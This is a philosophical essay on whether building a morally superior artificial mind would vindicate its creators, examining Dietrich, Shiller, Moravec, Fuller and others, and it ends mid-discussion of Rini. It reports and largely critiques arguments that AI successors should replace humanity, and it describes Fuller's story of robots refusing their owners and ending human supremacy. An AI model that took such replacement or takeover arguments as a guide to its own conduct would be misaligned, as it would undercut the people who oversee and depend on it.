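# Would Creating a Morally Superior Artificial Mind Vindicate Its Creators?

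## What it would mean for a creation to vindicate its creators

Some philosophers have asked whether people could build a machine that is morally better than they are, and how we should then judge the people who built it. Some writers hold that the achievement would prove human worth, add to it, or make up for the harm that humans have done. Others see the project as a sign of vanity, self-contempt, or a wish to avoid responsibility.

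The dispute is about a *successor*, meaning an artificial mind, or a population of them, meant to take over humanity's leading place, whether or not humans survive the change. Its *makers* are the people who create it, which can mean a team of engineers, the company that employs them or humanity as a whole. A successor *vindicates* its makers if its existence justifies judging them favourably.

### An imagined laboratory

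Suppose a company's engineers spend ten years building an artificial mind more honest, fair and compassionate than any human. It admits mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. When a hospital lets it ration a scarce drug, it gives the mayor's daughter no priority. It talks with lonely people without flattering them or rushing them. The directors plan to run many copies and gradually give them the work of judges, ministers and scientists. Years ago, the same company sold loans on terms it knew its poorer customers would misread, and some of those customers lost their homes.

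People start to argue about the makers. One man says that only people who were already good could build such a thing. His sister thinks the engineers were nothing special but have now done something splendid and are better people for it. A radio host says that the company has made up for the loans. A former customer who lost her house agrees that the mind is wonderful but thinks the directors are still crooks.

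These people disagree less than it seems, because some are judging the engineers and others the company, and they don't all mean the same thing by "worth".

### Goodness, status and well-being

The phrase "morally superior" is ambiguous even before the question of the mind's creators arises. It could mean that the mind is a better agent, that others owe it more, or that its life is more worth living.

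*Moral goodness* is how well a being judges, how good its motives are and how well it acts. By stipulation, the laboratory's mind is morally better than humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) describes the limiting case of a digital mind that starts life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to do right, and so never does wrong, whereas every human adult has a record of lapses. A morally better being need not have greater claims on other people or a more enjoyable life. A scrupulous nurse on a bad ward may be the best person in her town, but she has the same rights as her neighbours and a harder time than most of them.

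A being's *moral status* is how much its interests count in determining what others owe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has some moral status if and only if it matters morally for its own sake, even slightly. Many philosophers recognise a highest grade, full moral status, which brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. All beings with full moral status have it equally.

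The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, compares the usual view to a fuel gauge on which humans already read full, then considers how a being might rank higher. It might have far more of whatever gives humans their status. Classical utilitarians think this is the capacity for pleasure and pain, philosophers in Kant's line think it is rational capacity, and others point to friendship, work, play and imagination. The being might also have some capacity that humans lack and cannot conceive of, much as a sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency. Or the ordinary way of counting persons might not work for it. If a mind could split into a hundred copies at will and later merge again, there may be no fact about whether equal treatment means treating it as one person, as a hundred or as something in between, and for some purposes it might deserve more consideration than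 a single human. Such a mind could have this partly superhuman status even if it were spiteful and glum.

Schwitzgebel also gives the best reason to doubt that having more of the capacities humans already have would be enough for higher moral status. Nobody thinks that people who feel joy and sorrow keenly deserve more consideration than people of even temper, or that the more rational deserve more than the less rational. Plausibly, everyone above some threshold counts the same, in which case a superhuman mind would only be the equal of humans. He leaves two ways around this objection. The mind might have so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference becomes one of kind, or its interests might weigh more in practice even though its formal status is equal, as when utilitarians put humans before mice because human experience is richer. Writers on human enhancement also disagree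 about moral status. *Weak transhumanism* notes that Buchanan (2009) denies that enhancement could raise anyone's moral status, while J. Gray (2020) argues that radical enhancement could lower it.

The threshold objection looks decisive for the laboratory's mind, at least if only its goodness sets it apart. A saint and a petty swindler have the same right to life. The capacity to understand moral norms may well be part of what gives humans their moral status, but the swindler has that capacity too, even though he uses it badly. So the mind could be far kinder than its engineers without having a higher moral status than they do.

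*Well-being* is how good a life is for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral goodness with the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good while it remains an open question whether it is also good for the giver. Digital minds might have very high well-being and still be useless to everybody else. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, that mind does well as long as those stars exist. Philosophers who count only reasonable wishes would reject this example, but hedonists would still say that a mind designed for constant intense pleasure does well, even if it is useless to others.

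High well-being doesn't prove high moral status either. Those who believe in full moral status generally hold that killing a young person and killing an old one are equally wrong, even though the young person has much more to lose. Shulman and Bostrom therefore distinguish a "super-patient", which has superhuman moral status, from a "super-beneficiary", which is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

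The three have one real connection. Some theories of well-being list moral virtue among the things that make a life go well, along with knowledge, friendship and achievement. If such a theory is right, the laboratory's mind is better off in one respect simply because it is good. It could still be worse off overall, as the nurse is.

### What the makers could gain

The word "worth" is just as ambiguous when people apply it to the makers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) draws a useful distinction. Hudson's "evaluative respect" is the attitude people take to a fine scholar or a courageous person, and a person earns it by meeting a standard. Feinberg describes a different attitude, the recognition of a rightful claim to consideration, which people came to extend to everyone regardless of merit or ability.

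If worth means the kind everyone has regardless of merit, a creation cannot vindicate its creators, because that worth needs no vindication. The engineers had it before they started, and they and the rest of humanity would have kept it even if the engineers had built something vicious. Nobody's right to exist depends on whether the project succeeds. A successor can only bear on merit, and the interesting claims about vindication are all claims about merit.

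Within merit, the man, his sister and the radio host each made a different claim.

The man treats the mind as evidence that its makers were worthy. Suppose the mind learned honesty from years of talk with engineers who were honest out of habit. An outsider could then infer something about the engineers from the mind, roughly as one infers something about parents from a well-mannered child. But the inference only reveals a merit the engineers already had, and that merit doesn't give anyone back their house. The engineers would have been just as honest if the building had burned down the night before the launch, though the world would have had less reason to know it.

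His sister means *addition*, in which the making itself increases the makers' worth. An engineer might join for the salary and not care how the mind turns out. After a few years of arguing with colleagues about cruelty, she begins to care, and she then does slow, unglamorous work to keep cruelty out of the mind. The finished mind is not evidence that she was worthy when she arrived, because she was not especially worthy then. She had no great wrong to make up for either. But she has done something good for a good reason, and that improves her record. Someone who believes that deeds only reveal a fixed character will object that she must have had that goodness in her from the start. That is a substantive view about persons, and anyone who uses it to treat every addition as evidence needs to argue for it.

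The radio host claims *redemption*, in which a new deed makes up for an old wrong. Suppose the directors, ashamed of the loans, built the mind largely to trace and repay the families they had cheated, and spent the company's fortune on it. Suppose also that this made full amends. The directors would then be morally equal to bankers who never cheated anyone, but no better. The mind would also not show that they were decent people when they sold the loans, since selling them showed the opposite.

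Redemption and evidence are in tension. The more convincingly a successor shows that its makers were good all along, the less there is to redeem. A defender can consistently claim both that humanity committed crimes and that it has proven noble, because good people do commit wrongs, but the two claims need different support. In *After the Humans are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich imagines machines that may pity humans yet feel some appreciation because humans finally did the right thing. The word "finally" suggests that humans had past wrongs to make up for, even as they did something good.

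### Separate questions about the successor, its makers and the human future

A valuable successor can have makers with little merit. Suppose a rival firm steals the laboratory's design, mistypes a setting and by luck ends up with an equally good mind. Patients in its hospitals would fare just as well, but nobody would praise the thieves for it. Makers can also have merit without producing a superior mind. A third team might work with complete integrity for ten years and, because the task is hard, produce a mind of only average decency.

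The mind made by luck would also have the same moral status as the original. Shulman and Bostrom repeat a principle from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that minds that function alike and have the same conscious experience are equal in moral status, even if they came about differently. So what others owe the successor does not depend on whether its makers were noble or greedy.

People disagree even about whether adding such minds to the world is valuable. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people who think it important to create good new lives would find a future full of flourishing digital minds immensely attractive. Others follow Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", and they see no duty to create any. The case for creating the laboratory's mind is stronger than most, because its kindness benefits patients and lonely people who already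 exist.

Whether humans should step aside is a separate question from whether the creators are vindicated. *Successionism* is the view that replacing humanity with sufficiently valuable AI would be acceptable or good. One can reject it and still think the engineers deserve great praise. If a kinder family moves in next door, the older residents do not have to leave. One can also accept successionism without thinking anyone is vindicated. If equally good minds arrived from another planet, any argument that humans ought to make way for a better mind would still apply, but no human would deserve credit for those minds. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich moves from the machines' moral superiority to a human duty to build them and then exit "with some dignity", but each step needs its own defence.

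The usual utilitarian argument for humans stepping aside depends on how much well-being the new minds get from each unit of resources, not on their moral goodness. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, a simple utilitarian view implies that humans ought to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful, even if the super-beneficiaries are perfectly selfish. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. By total utilitarian standards, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as desirable as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make enormous wealth possible. Humans could therefore have a comfortable future even if their successors had very strong claims to resources.

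It also matters whose merit is being judged. The customer who lost her house was judging the directors, and she could have thought well of the engineers without contradicting herself. Humanity is a much larger group, which includes people who campaigned against the laboratory, people who never heard of it and everyone who died before it opened. A few hundred engineers are a small and unusual sample of that group, so their honesty is weak evidence about everyone else's. But humanity may deserve more credit than the engineers if the mind owes its fairness mostly to centuries of moral argument by people whom the company never paid. The difference between the engineers and humanity matters even more for redemption. An eighteenth-century slave trader and a present-day programmer both belong to humanity, but it would take an argument to show that the programmer's work could redeem anything the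 trader did.

Judging the claim takes less work if the questions are taken in a suitable order, because a clear "no" to an early question can make later ones unnecessary. For instance, if the mind is not morally better than humans, its makers may deserve praise for trying, but not for creating a superior mind. The questions need not include successionism, because none of the answers below depends on it.

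1. Who are the makers in this claim (engineers, company or humanity), and does the speaker mean evidence, addition or redemption?
2. Is the successor better in moral goodness, as opposed to status or well-being, and how could morally flawed people tell?
3. How much *credit* do these makers get, that is, what share of the successor's goodness counts in favour of those who caused it?
4. Does the success itself prove that the makers were good enough already? An argument of this kind uses the creation to revise the very premises about human failings that made a better mind seem desirable, so it needs checking separately.
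5. What were the makers' motives, and whom did they wrong, both before the project and in the course of it? A judge who has got this far with favourable answers still has to decide whether the people they wronged, like the woman who lost her house, have a complaint that no amount of goodness in the machine can answer.

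## The case that building a better successor would redeem humanity

Eric Dietrich makes the fullest argument that people ought to build their own moral superiors. He has published it at least three times: in an artificial intelligence journal in 2001, in a popular version, *After the Humans are Gone*, in 2007, and in a longer chapter, *Homo sapiens 2.0*, in 2011. He concludes that humanity should build machines better than itself and then go extinct. When Dietrich writes that "we" should build them, he means humanity as a whole.

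Dietrich's 2007 version opens with the harm humans do. They are wiping out other species so fast that he compares them to asteroids, and they lie, steal, rape and murder among themselves. In the 2011 chapter Dietrich starts from a duty instead, and the argument then goes in five steps:

1. People are morally required to become more moral. Every day they do horrible things to each other and to animals. Horrible things ought not to happen, and people will only stop if they improve on their present level. Morality is unusual in this respect, since nobody does wrong by staying bad at algebra.
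2. Humans are *morally bounded*, his term for a species that cannot improve morally beyond a certain point. Evolution left them with tendencies that education cannot remove.
3. Some human things are worth keeping, such as art and science.
4. Machines could carry these on without the evolved tendencies.
5. So humanity has a duty to build such machines, and once they exist humans should leave.

The argument's first step is that people have a duty to improve themselves, but its last step is that they should make something else. A drunk who cannot stop drinking does not fulfill his duty to improve himself by raising a sober son. Dietrich's best answer is that the purpose of the duty is to harm as few living things as possible. If so, it may not matter who brings about the reduction in harm.

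Building the machines and leaving the planet have separate justifications. If humans left, the harm they do would stop whether or not they had built the machines. The machines would keep art and science going, and they have to be good mainly so that the harm does not start again. Dietrich partly makes this point in 2007, when he writes that humankind "shouldn't just go extinct" because parts of it are worth preserving. He says much less about why humans could not stay on alongside better machines that might teach or restrain them. His reason is that human existence would by then be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental", but pointlessness is a poor reason for anyone to go.

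### The Copernican turn

Dietrich calls moral growth the *Copernican turn*. A child learns that other people are real in the same way she is, with their own fears, hopes and pains. The hard part is concluding that since she matters and they are like her, they matter too. Just as Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe, a person who makes this turn stops treating herself as the centre. The further she takes it, the more moral she is. Societies make the turn slowly. Dietrich points out that only 150 years ago whole societies thought slavery perfectly decent, and that people still practise it although every country has banned it.

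Dietrich expects machines to finish the turn at once. He argues that humans are machines made of meat and are conscious, so a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious too. In his view, sympathy is the conscious experience of making the turn, so a machine that makes the turn will feel sympathy. Once it sees that some others matter, it will easily extend the thought to everyone. It would know that slavery is wrong as soon as it considered the idea. Dietrich infers that such a machine would not kill us, because it would be our moral superior from the start.

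The argument is weakest on sympathy. Dietrich says early in the chapter that reason alone is not enough to make the turn, because sympathy is part of it, but he later says that the turn itself produces sympathy. If a machine needs sympathy to make the turn, engineers must build it in, and he does not explain how. If reasoning alone is enough, it is hard to see why so many clever people are wicked, a fact Dietrich himself uses as evidence that intelligence is not enough. A skilled torturer's methods work because he knows that his victim feels pain as he does.

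The turn also begins from the thought that one matters oneself, a starting point that evolution gave humans. A machine with no evolved concern for its own fate might have nothing to generalise from, so its engineers would have to supply that starting point too.

Fully accepting that everybody matters would settle fewer moral questions than Dietrich's example of slavery implies. He concedes in the 2007 version that the machines, though far more moral than humans, still would not know whether right and wrong depend on an act's results or on the nature of the act itself. They could therefore all accept that everybody matters and still disagree about whether to lie to save a life.

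### What Dietrich says about the makers

Dietrich's claim about the makers is one sentence long: after building the machines, "perhaps we could exit with some dignity", with the thought that humanity had finally done its best. The 2007 magazine text has "bow out with some dignity" instead. Both versions include "perhaps" and "some", so the claim is modest.

It does not treat the successor as evidence that humanity was good all along. Dietrich has just argued that humans are bad in ways they cannot fix, and he would undercut that premise if he took the machines as proof of hidden virtue. (Some critics think the argument defeats itself at about this point.)

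The sentence fits the second sense of vindication, addition, much better, because humanity would improve its record by doing one fine thing at the end. Elsewhere in the chapter, Dietrich treats leaving as an act of courage, writing that if humans fail to replace themselves, nature will eventually do "what we lacked the courage to do". A species that showed such courage would deserve some credit for it.

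Dietrich needs a further argument for redemption, because a late good deed does not always make up for earlier bad ones. A man who neglected his children for thirty years may behave well on his deathbed and die with some dignity, but his children may still have every right to be angry. To get from dignity to redemption, Dietrich would have to explain how the machines make amends to the people and animals that humans harmed, most of whom will be dead. He comes closest when he promises that the machines will let the rest of the world live, but while that would be good for future animals, it would do nothing for past ones.

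Humanity's motive for building a successor is also a problem. Dietrich thinks people will surely build intelligent machines if they have the ability and the time, because they are curious and like to tinker. If so, building them might show no more virtue than a teenager shows in taking apart a radio. Most of the merit would then have to lie in making the machines kind and in humanity's leaving.

Dietrich's remark that the machines may pity humans yet appreciate them is weaker support than it seems. He makes it while describing an objection to his own view, which he calls Weinberg's Problem after the physicist Steven Weinberg. The objection is that people would give the machines a purely scientific picture of the world. The machines would never have seen the sun as a god, and nothing would fill them with awe. They would therefore make no art or profound science, and would spend their lives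 being good and looking after things. Their pity and appreciation for humans are part of this rather bleak description.

Dietrich replies that the machines would find plenty to wonder at, since philosophical problems would baffle them as much as they baffle humans. He neither defends nor withdraws the remark about appreciation. Even if he meant it, it would only be a guess about what the machines would feel, and they could be grateful to humans yet wrong about what they owe them.

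### Are humans morally bounded?

The case for a moral limit rests on three examples, and all three have aged badly.

The first is child abuse. Dietrich says the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed is whether the child has a stepfather, and he cites Margo Wilson and Martin Daly's book *Homicide* (1988). He compares stepfathers to male langurs, monkeys that kill the infants of the previous dominant male when they take over a troop. Daly and Wilson had concluded from British figures that stepfathers fatally assaulted young children at over 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson re-examined those figures in *Child homicides by stepfathers* (2019), and with newer data they found a ratio of about 16. Stepfathers of small children tend to be young, and young men are more violent, so the researchers also allowed for the father's age. The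 ratio for stepfathers who lived with the child then fell to about 6, and the researchers found no extra risk for children above the age of four.

Evolution may well be part of the explanation for the sixfold risk. But these killings are very rare, so nearly all stepfathers never come close to committing one. We can use the ratio to help identify who is most at risk, but we can't conclude from it that men cannot learn to love other men's children, since a great many do.

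Dietrich explains group hatred by group selection, the theory that evolution favoured groups whose members cooperated with each other and not with outsiders. He says that which groups a person hates depends on history, while the tendency to hate some group is genetic. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) reports an experiment that supports the claim about history better than the claim about genes. Volunteers followed an argument between two racially mixed teams and then tried to remember who had said what. People tend to confuse speakers they have put in the same category, so the volunteers' mistakes showed which categories they were using. When the teams wore different coloured shirts, the volunteers came to sort the speakers more by team and less by race within a few minutes.

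The volunteers still sorted people into sides, so Dietrich may be right that humans readily notice who is with whom. But the experiment didn't measure hatred, and whether people hate the other side seems to depend on circumstances. Dietrich partly grants this when he says that animosity arises where groups openly compete.

Dietrich's last example is rape, where he follows Thornhill and Palmer's *A Natural History of Rape* (2000). He argues that most victims are of prime reproductive age, that most rapists are young men, and that rape occurs in every society and in many other animals. He concludes that rape must be either an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations for mating, and that "either way" it is part of the human blueprint. *Rape as an adaptation*, a review of the book by the biologists Coyne and Berry (2000), cites an American survey in which 29% of victims had been under eleven,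 too young to conceive. The rapists' age is also weak evidence for Dietrich's claim, because young men commit most robberies too.

His "either way" is the larger mistake. Reading is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and whole countries have gone from almost nobody reading to almost everybody. If rape is a by-product too, we can infer very little from that about how common it has to be. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (2013), in *Female Victims of Sexual Violence*, estimated from household surveys that the rate of rape and sexual assault against women and girls fell by 58% between 1995 and 2010. Such surveys miss many assaults, so the exact figure is uncertain, but if even half of that fall was real, genetic change did not cause it.

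Even if all three examples are correct, humans might not be morally bounded. At most, the examples would show that people have some bad tendencies. Dietrich needs to show that people cannot become much better than they already are. Yet he opens the same chapter by describing how societies came to reject slavery and racial discrimination. Someone writing in 1700 could have made his argument with slavery as the main example.

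Dietrich could retreat to the weaker claim that building good machines would be quicker than improving people. That is more plausible, but it depends on the machines leaving out the bad parts of the human mind. In the 2007 version of his argument, he proposes finding the mind's algorithms and deleting some of the parts responsible for the worst behaviour. Those parts may be hard to separate from the rest. The preference for one's own kin that he blames for cruelty to stepchildren also leads parents to care for their own children. Machines that learn from human examples may also pick up human faults, even without an evolutionary past of their own. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply in a debate about robot successors, concedes that machine learning cannot guarantee successors much better than humans, because they would rest on human concepts "in all relevant respects".

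### Shiller's argument from better lives

One can also argue for replacement without saying that humans are wicked. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. He objects to the cruelty and prejudice in human life, but also to joint pain, ageing and wanting things one cannot have. He argues that artificial creatures could have much better lives and would use land and energy more efficiently.

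Shiller then needs a reason to care about lives that have not yet begun. Most people accept that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain now, even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so no particular future person would have been better off under it. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. He argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept a Future Beneficence Principle: where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should, even if this changes who will exist. When a choice determines who will exist, no fixed group is made better or worse off, so a rule against choosing the lower level of well-being looks much like a rule in favour of choosing the higher one.

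Shiller's *Artificial Replacement Thesis* is that once people can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives and make better use of resources, they should arrange for humanity to die out and give the resources to those creatures. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He also allows that a small number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity.

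The argument depends most on the phrase "comparatively low cost". Many people want grandchildren, or want their language, religion or town to outlast them. Shiller regards attachment to the species as a bias, like bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The philosopher Bernard Williams disputed that comparison in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans, and he thought that a human who sided with them would have misunderstood something about loyalty. Even if Williams was wrong, a loss can be serious for the person who suffers it when an impartial judge would not share her preference. If billions of people would grieve over the end of humanity, the cost is not "comparatively low" and the principle no longer applies.

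Shiller's thesis doesn't depend on whether humans are good or bad. It would apply equally to morally perfect people with physical ailments, provided that somebody could design happier creatures. He expects our successors to be kinder as well as better off, but his argument doesn't depend on their kindness. He even finds it about as plausible that people should replace all animal life with artificial creatures, to end the suffering of wild animals. Dietrich wants to save the animals from humans, so although both think humans should give way to successors, they disagree about nearly everything else.

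Shiller says little about the makers. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", though perhaps not an obligation, and says humans need only have "the grace to step out of the way". This is praise for humanity, and it fits the addition sense. But the praise is small, because he recommends replacement only if existing people would lose comparatively little, which is not much of a sacrifice. He never suggests that replacement would atone for anything humans did before.

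### Nietzsche, Moravec and Fuller on being surpassed

Friedrich Nietzsche praised the people who prepare for a successor more than either Dietrich or Shiller does, though he was not writing about machines. At the start of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that man's greatness lies in being a bridge and not a goal. The bridge leads to the *overman*, a higher kind of being. Zarathustra says he loves the person who works and invents to build the overman a house, and who is willing to perish for it.

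This strong claim makes the makers' worth depend on what they help bring about, but Zarathustra praises only the few who sacrifice themselves to the task. When he describes the "last man", who wants only comfort, the crowd shouts that it would rather have him than the overman, and nothing in the scene vindicates the crowd. The overman would also hardly appreciate humanity, since Zarathustra says that man will be to him what the ape is to man, a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment. Nor is the overman a good model for Dietrich's machine, because Dietrich puts sympathy at the centre of morality, while Nietzsche was suspicious of pity and of most of what his contemporaries called goodness.

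The roboticist Hans Moravec described the successors as humanity's children. In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) reproduced on organism.earth, he foresaw a world in which the human race has been usurped by "its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. He told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism* (1995) that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does.

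Moravec gives the makers of artificial minds very little credit, even though parents can take pride in their children. He told Platt that people like himself are like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, because progress happens to people much as evolution does. In one of his scenarios, the decisive step is an accident. A company goes bankrupt and leaves its robotic research division in space with nobody in charge, and the robots evolve on their own and eventually take over the Earth. Moravec expects them to be interested in their human ancestors much as people are interested in the origins of life, but people can be curious about the first cells without admiring them.

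Moravec also differs from Dietrich on what is wrong with humans. He says that people have a "Stone Age brain" and live in cities of strangers, doing work that evolution never fitted them for. Being badly adapted is not a moral failing, so on this account there is little for the robots to redeem.

Robert Fuller, a physicist and former college president who writes about dignity, comes closest to a story in which humanity earns an honourable place. He thinks people could raise intelligent robots to represent the better side of human nature, rather than pass on their worst qualities, and so end what he calls the era of human predation. In his scenario, the first owners tell their robots to build smarter ones, and the owners dismantle any that refuse. The robots object to being slaves. Most humans respond harshly, but one group frees its robots and treats them as equals. The freed robots then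 design successors that permanently end human supremacy and explore the galaxy while "reserving an honored place for Homo Sapiens".

In Fuller's story, the makers deserve credit for giving up power over robots they could have kept exploiting, though they also have a selfish motive, since free robots are more productive. But the robots give an honoured place to the whole species, including the people who sold disobedient robots for spare parts, when only one group deserves the credit. Fuller can explain this because his robots generously adopt a principle of universal dignity, which gives everyone a place regardless of merit, so the people who receive dignity this way have not earned it.

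### Successionism today

These writers arrive at successionism, or something close to it, for different reasons. Dietrich thinks replacement is a duty because machines would behave better. Shiller thinks it would be good because the machines' lives would go better. Moravec mostly thinks it is coming anyway and will be more interesting than "the same old human soap opera". A person can accept any one of these reasons without accepting the others.

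The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella defines a *worthy successor* as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In June 2025 he hosted about a hundred people at a San Francisco mansion to discuss what such a successor would need. In her Wired report on the gathering, *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (2025), Kylie Robison wrote that he stressed two traits: consciousness, and the capacity to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. He told her that, if anything, he wanted AI progress to slow down so that it went in the right direction.

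Faggella's definition sets no requirements for the makers, so a machine that a careless company built by luck would pass his test. "Worthy" describes the successor's fitness to take over, but it is easy to assume that whoever produces something worthy must be worthy too.

Some people in the industry do not seem to claim even that much. Laura Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where all the guests worked in AI. One guest recalled the host marvelling that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The host said they could upload their minds instead, and that they were lucky to have been born at the right time.

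## How flawed makers could tell that their successor is morally better

Dietrich thinks it would be obvious that his machines were better than humans. But at first, only humans could judge them. If human moral judgement is corrupt, nobody should trust humans' conclusion that the machines are better. People who are wrong about how to treat strangers may also be wrong about which machine treats strangers well. If human moral judgement is reliable, humans already have some of the goodness that Dietrich says they lack.

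This dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Moral goodness covers motives and actions as well as judgement, and most of Dietrich's complaints are about what people do. A man who cheats his business partner usually knows that he is cheating. Humans could be good judges who behave badly, and so could recognise a mind that does what they know they should do but don't. This answer implies, however, that humans are more to blame for their wrongs, since they knew better.

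People are also fairly good at judging quarrels in which they have no stake, but much worse at judging their own. The laboratory's engineers can probably tell that the mind was right to give the mayor's daughter no priority. They would be less reliable judges if it told them that their salaries were unjust or that they should stop eating meat, and unfortunately they most need a better mind for questions like these.

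Humans may be able to confirm that a machine meets the moral standards they already accept better than they do, but confirming that its standards are better than theirs is much harder.

### The critic who cannot sing

Perhaps people can recognise moral goodness that they lack, just as a music critic who cannot sing can tell a great soprano from a good one.

People can recognize some virtues that they lack. A coward knows courage when he sees it, and he may admire it more than brave people do because he knows how frightened he would have been. But people often fail to recognize a virtue that is itself a kind of perception, because they lack the ability they would need to judge it. A man who does not notice that his jokes humiliate his wife will just think that a friend who avoids such jokes is dull.

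The critic has also heard hundreds of sopranos, and she can compare her opinion with those of other critics and of the singers themselves. Nobody has comparable experience with minds that are morally better than any human.

People may be able to follow moral arguments that they could not have devised, just as many students can follow a proof that they could never have found. If a morally better mind gave arguments for its views, people could check them step by step, and some would change their minds, as some readers of abolitionist pamphlets did. But a moral argument persuades only readers who accept its premises. A slaveholder who was sure that his slaves were not fully human could follow every step of an argument for their freedom and still reject it.

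### The bootstrapping problem

Philosophers met a similar difficulty when they debated whether to improve people's morals biologically. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human morality evolved for life in small groups and copes badly with climate change and weapons that can kill millions. They thought education would probably not be enough, so scientists should also look for drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic and just.

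The *bootstrapping problem* is that the people who would choose the treatment, test it and decide who gets it are the same people who need it. The philosopher John Harris, a critic of Persson and Savulescu, argued that the dispositions behind wickedness are also necessary for virtue, which makes the choice harder. A drug that removed aggression might also remove the anger that leads people to stand up to a bully. Somebody would have to decide how much anger to keep, and a committee of timid people would probably keep very little.

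Flawed people can sometimes improve themselves. A bad-tempered father can ask his wife, on a calm day, to tell him whenever he starts shouting. He uses his judgement while it is good to guard against later lapses. A society could do something similar by making small improvements and letting the slightly better people who result choose the next ones. But this only works if the early steps go in the right direction. A society that mistook obedience for goodness would make its children more obedient, and they would be even surer than their parents that obedience was the right goal.

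Moral improvement is in one way harder to judge in machines than in people, because a new machine has no earlier self and nobody has known it for long. If a woman takes a drug to become kinder, her sister can compare her with the person she was last year. But machines are easier to test, because engineers can put copies of the same machine through thousands of situations and change one detail at a time, which no doctor could do with a patient.

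An early program called MedEthEx shows the bootstrapping problem in a simple form. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, a professional medical ethicist trained it with cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. She rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which response was right overall. The program worked out a rule that fitted all her answers and applied it to new cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated what one ethicist would have said.

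That is still useful, because the program would give her considered opinion even when she was tired or in a hurry. But if she put too little weight on autonomy, the program would do the same every time.

### Successors made from human concepts

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça faced this problem when they imagined an Earth where no carbon-based life could survive. They proposed silicon successors with human-like dispositions, which engineers would produce by instructing an AI system rather than by copying anyone's mind. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, they replied to the philosopher Walter Glannon's commentary on their article.

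Somebody would have to choose which human dispositions the successors got. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that this choice is "extremely problematic", because people disagree about morality. They hope that machine learning could make it more effective and less controversial. It might well be less controversial if people no longer had to argue over a list of virtues, but someone would still have to choose the human examples that the machine learns from, and that choice could be just as biased.

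Glannon also raised the "freedom to fall", Harris's phrase, taken from Milton, for the freedom to do wrong, and asked whether always making the right decision would make a machine superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that no machine would be infallible. The successors they imagine would start without some human biases and some of the selfish and aggressive tendencies that humans inherited. These successors would need enough freedom to cope with a changing environment, so nobody could predict what kind of society they would build.

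Lavazza and Vilaça agree with Glannon that successors based on human concepts are not guaranteed to be much better, but they add that human moral concepts would not apply to successors totally different from humans. Calling such successors "better" would then mean nothing. This is the same dilemma as before, applied to concepts instead of judgement.

There may be no guarantee, but a mind could be much better than humans by the standards of concepts humans already have. Abolitionists and slaveholders could use the same concept of fairness, and the abolitionists applied it to more people. A mind that had only the ordinary concept of fairness, but applied it every time, however much it lost by doing so, would be morally better than almost anyone who has ever lived. Lavazza and Vilaça partly make this point when they say that humans have made undeniable moral progress without ever having a view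 from outside humanity.

### Rini's robots

The philosopher Regina Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, asks what would happen if people tried to build machines with a morality beyond the human one. She contrasts two views of morality. On the "Celestial" view, which she finds in Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, morality is objective and binds every being that can make choices. On the "Organic" view of Aristotle, Hume and Bernard Williams, it grows out of the nature of a particular kind of being.

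If the Celestial view is right and humans are getting morality wrong, robots should be better than humans. Rini imagines a driverless car taking your two children to school when three children you don't know appear on a slippery road. The car can hit them, or it can swerve into a flooded ditch where your children will almost certainly drown. It swerves, because three lives are more than two. You are horrified, but on this view that is only because evolution made you care too much about your own children. (Kant might well have been horrified too. The car's reasoning is utilitarian, and not everyone who thinks morality is objective would accept it.)

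Rini then asks how "morally defective humans" could design such a machine. They might let it teach itself, as the program AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go better than anyone could have taught it. In 2016, AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some experts thought was a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win. The rules of Go determine who has won, but morality has no such rules that everyone can consult. If people already knew what counted as winning in morality, they would not need the machine.

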